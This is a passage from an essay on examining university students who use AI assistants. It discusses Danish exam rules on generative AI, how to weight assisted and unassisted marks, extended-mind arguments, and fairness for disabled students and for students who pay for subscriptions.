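The national rules are now much stricter. Styrelsen for Undervisning og Kvalitet's *Bekendtgørelse om gymnasiale prøver, prøver i de almene voksenuddannelser m.v*, an order that the ministry's education agency issued in January 2026, requires candidates' work to be independent and their own. Candidates may bring any material on paper or saved on their own computers, unless the rules for a particular examination forbid it. They may not bring phones, and they need specific permission to use the internet or digital tools such as generative AI. A school must remove a candidate who uses a forbidden aid, although in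 upper secondary courses it can give a grade of −3 instead.

Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet's *Hjælpemiddeloversigt til de gymnasiale prøver* (2026), the ministry's list of permitted aids, sets out the exceptions. In subjects such as programming, informatics and technology, candidates may use generative AI in the way they used it in class, as long as the work is independently their own. If they have to write a report, they may not use AI to plan or draft it. The written mathematics examination has two parts. Candidates do the first on paper with only an official collection of formulae. For the second, they must have mathematical software but may not use commands that generate text, such as those in a Maple package that connects to ChatGPT.

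Individual schools add their own checks. Frederiksberg Gymnasium (2026) forbids candidates to communicate through services such as Messenger, OneNote and Google Drive, and spot-checks which online resources they have opened.

Lena is at university, so these rules don't apply to her. If they did, in many of the examinations she could bring her list of rules, saved as a file on her computer, but couldn't open the assistant. The list also meets the coupling conditions better than the assistant's fresh replies do. The Danish order's requirement of independent work has a similar result, but it doesn't depend on any theory about where minds end.

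Denmark is also testing a more permissive approach. Styrelsen for Undervisning og Kvalitet (2025) describes a trial in English examinations that follows the expert group's recommendation to examine students both with and without digital aids. Candidates write partly on paper and partly in a closed text field on a computer. In the oral examination, they may use any aid, including generative AI. Malay Mail (2025) reported that they would have an hour to prepare a topic with any tool and would then present it in person to an examiner. The examiner can then see how a candidate has used the AI's help, while the written papers test what she can do without it.

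The government has since become more cautious about essays written at home. According to The Guardian's *Students using AI to cheat will face stricter rules, says Danish government* (2026), pupils will have to defend their essays orally. The government will also encourage them to do written assignments at school, under controls that include screen monitoring.

### Ninety with the assistant and forty-five without

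A two-part examination gives each student two marks, and someone has to decide how much each mark counts. Suppose Lena scores 90 with the assistant and 45 without it, while her classmate Jonas scores 80 and 70.

| Weighting | Lena | Jonas | Who ranks first | What the mark claims to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted work only | 90 | 80 | Lena | The quality of work each can produce with the assistant |
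| Half and half | 67.5 | 75 | Jonas | Overall ability, if both kinds of work matter equally |
| Unassisted work only | 45 | 70 | Jonas | What each has learned to do alone |

If *w* is the share of the mark that comes from assisted work, the two students tie when:

90*w* + 45(1 − *w*) = 80*w* + 70(1 − *w*)

This gives *w* = 25/35, or about 71%. Lena ranks first only if assisted work counts for more than that. The weighting doesn't change what either student produced, so the tutor should choose the weighting based on the aims of the course before anyone sits the examination.

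Averages also hide weaknesses. With equal weights, Lena gets a respectable 67.5, although she would fail the unassisted part if its pass mark were 50. If her next course requires her to choose tests without an assistant, the tutor should require a pass in each part. The tutor may not need to combine the marks. As Heersmink and Knight note, some assessments rank students and others check whether each student has met a set standard. An employer or a later teacher would learn more from "90 with an assistant, 45 without" than from 67.5.

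Hernández-Orallo's idea of judging people by their contribution suggests comparing each student's assisted score with the assistant's own. Suppose the assistant, working alone, would score 85 on the paper. Lena's score with its help is then five points higher, and Jonas's is five points lower. She may have corrected some of its mistakes, while he may have overruled some of its right answers. This is hard to see from the table, where Jonas looks like the stronger statistician. But five points on one paper could be luck, so the tutor would need several papers to tell.

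### Does taking the assistant away wrong the student?

Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with their person. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos go further and argue that deliberately damaging a tool that is properly integrated into someone's thinking is a personal assault. Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, replies that this conclusion may simply follow from redescribing the tool as part of the person. If Carter and Palermos mean more than that, he argues, they wrongly assume that the moral right against assault protects people better than the right against damage to their property.

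That reply seems right about Otto. Destroying his notebook would be terrible even if it were only his property, because of what he would lose. An examination ban is much milder than damage. Lena knows about it in advance and gets the assistant back two hours later with her list intact. She would have a better complaint if her course had encouraged her to use the assistant all term and then banned it from the examination without warning. That would be unfair whether or not the assistant was part of her mind.

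The argument is more pressing for disabled students. Cassinadri and Fasoli examine a version by Caroline King and Karina Vold about Dana, who has a learning disability and uses a graphic organiser, a tool for laying out information, to plan and make decisions. On the embedded view, King says, the more Dana relies on the organiser, the less of the thinking is hers. This implies that she is less capable than other students, and so marginalises her. On the extended view, the organiser is part of her cognitive system and she gets full credit. King concludes that we have a moral reason to prefer the extended view.

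Cassinadri and Fasoli object to inferring what is true from what would be morally better. They want to find the best description of how people use tools first, and then draw moral conclusions from it. They also argue that the inference tacitly assumes that depending on a tool makes a person less worthy. Counting the tool as part of Dana's mind spares her this judgement only by making her count as independent. They would rather reject the judgement, since everyone's abilities depend on support from other people and things.

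Cassinadri and Fasoli add two students with the same disability. Ava leaves all her planning and decisions to ChatGPT. Emma refuses any help, works very hard and gets poor results. If both tools extend the mind, Dana and Ava seem to deserve the same credit, even though Dana still has to organise, update and interpret the information herself. Emma does the most thinking in her own head but shows less understanding of her limits than the other two. Cassinadri and Fasoli conclude that teachers should also value skill in handling tools and good judgement about when to use them. They think teachers who take the embedded view can recognise both.

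Their criticism works against King and Vold, who don't say when a tool is integrated enough to count. It works less well against the extended mind thesis itself, because many of its defenders do set conditions, as Cassinadri and Fasoli accept. Those defenders could also distinguish Dana from Ava by asking how much each contributed.

Disabled students have a right to their tools whether or not the extended mind thesis is true. Under the Danish order, Styrelsen for Undervisning og Kvalitet lets the head of a school allow extra tools when a disabled candidate needs them to be on an equal footing with others, provided the tools don't change the level of the examination. Students who have tested as dyslexic may use the reading and writing software their school has assigned them. By this reasoning, Dana should have her organiser in a history examination, where it helps her show what she knows.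 The case would be harder if the examination were meant to test planning.

The Danish order bars schools from offering generative AI, even as an extra tool for disabled candidates. The ban is simple to enforce and would stop Ava from handing over the decisions an examiner wants to see. But it rules out uses that might leave the level of the examination unchanged, such as having an AI put the instructions into simpler words. Judging each case individually, as the order requires for other tools, would be fairer to these candidates.

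### Students who can pay for more

An examination that allows any assistant favours whoever has the best one. Suppose Lena pays for a subscription and scores 90 in the assisted part, while Jonas uses a free version and scores 80. If he would have scored 87 with her assistant, seven of the ten points between them come from the subscription.

The university can remove most of this advantage by giving everyone the same assistant in the examination, with the same model and usage limits. It should also provide the assistant from the start of term, because students who first use it in the examination will be slower with it. But Wheeler's argument for personal technology is a reason against a shared system, which won't contain Lena's saved rules or fit her habits. Following the Danish treatment of notes, the university could compromise by providing a common assistant but letting students bring files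 they have prepared themselves. A student with a better assistant at home could still bring better files, so the tutor might limit the files' length or ask the student to explain them.

Banning assistants from the examination hall doesn't remove the inequality either, because access during the course can also affect how much students learn. A student who can afford a patient, accurate AI tutor all year may learn more before a closed examination, or she may use it to copy better answers and learn less.

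### Signs that an arrangement is going wrong

No tutor will get all of this right the first time. Some signs of trouble are visible before the final examination:

- Marks for assisted homework rise from one year to the next, while marks on comparable closed tests fall.
- Students ask for as many hints in December as they did in October, although the help was supposed to end.
- Students submit good analyses but can't say why they chose the test, or what they would change if the plants had grown in pairs.
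- They find fewer planted errors as the term goes on.
- The assistant gets about the same mark alone as most students get with it.
- Students with paid subscriptions do better in the assisted part than equally able students without them.
- A disabled student loses a tool that has nothing to do with the skill being examined, or gets one that performs that skill for her.
- Invigilators can't tell whether candidates are following the rule. The Danish ministry's list lets schools urge teachers not to give access to online material that is hard to monitor, such as YouTube videos, and suggests that pupils take notes on a video beforehand.
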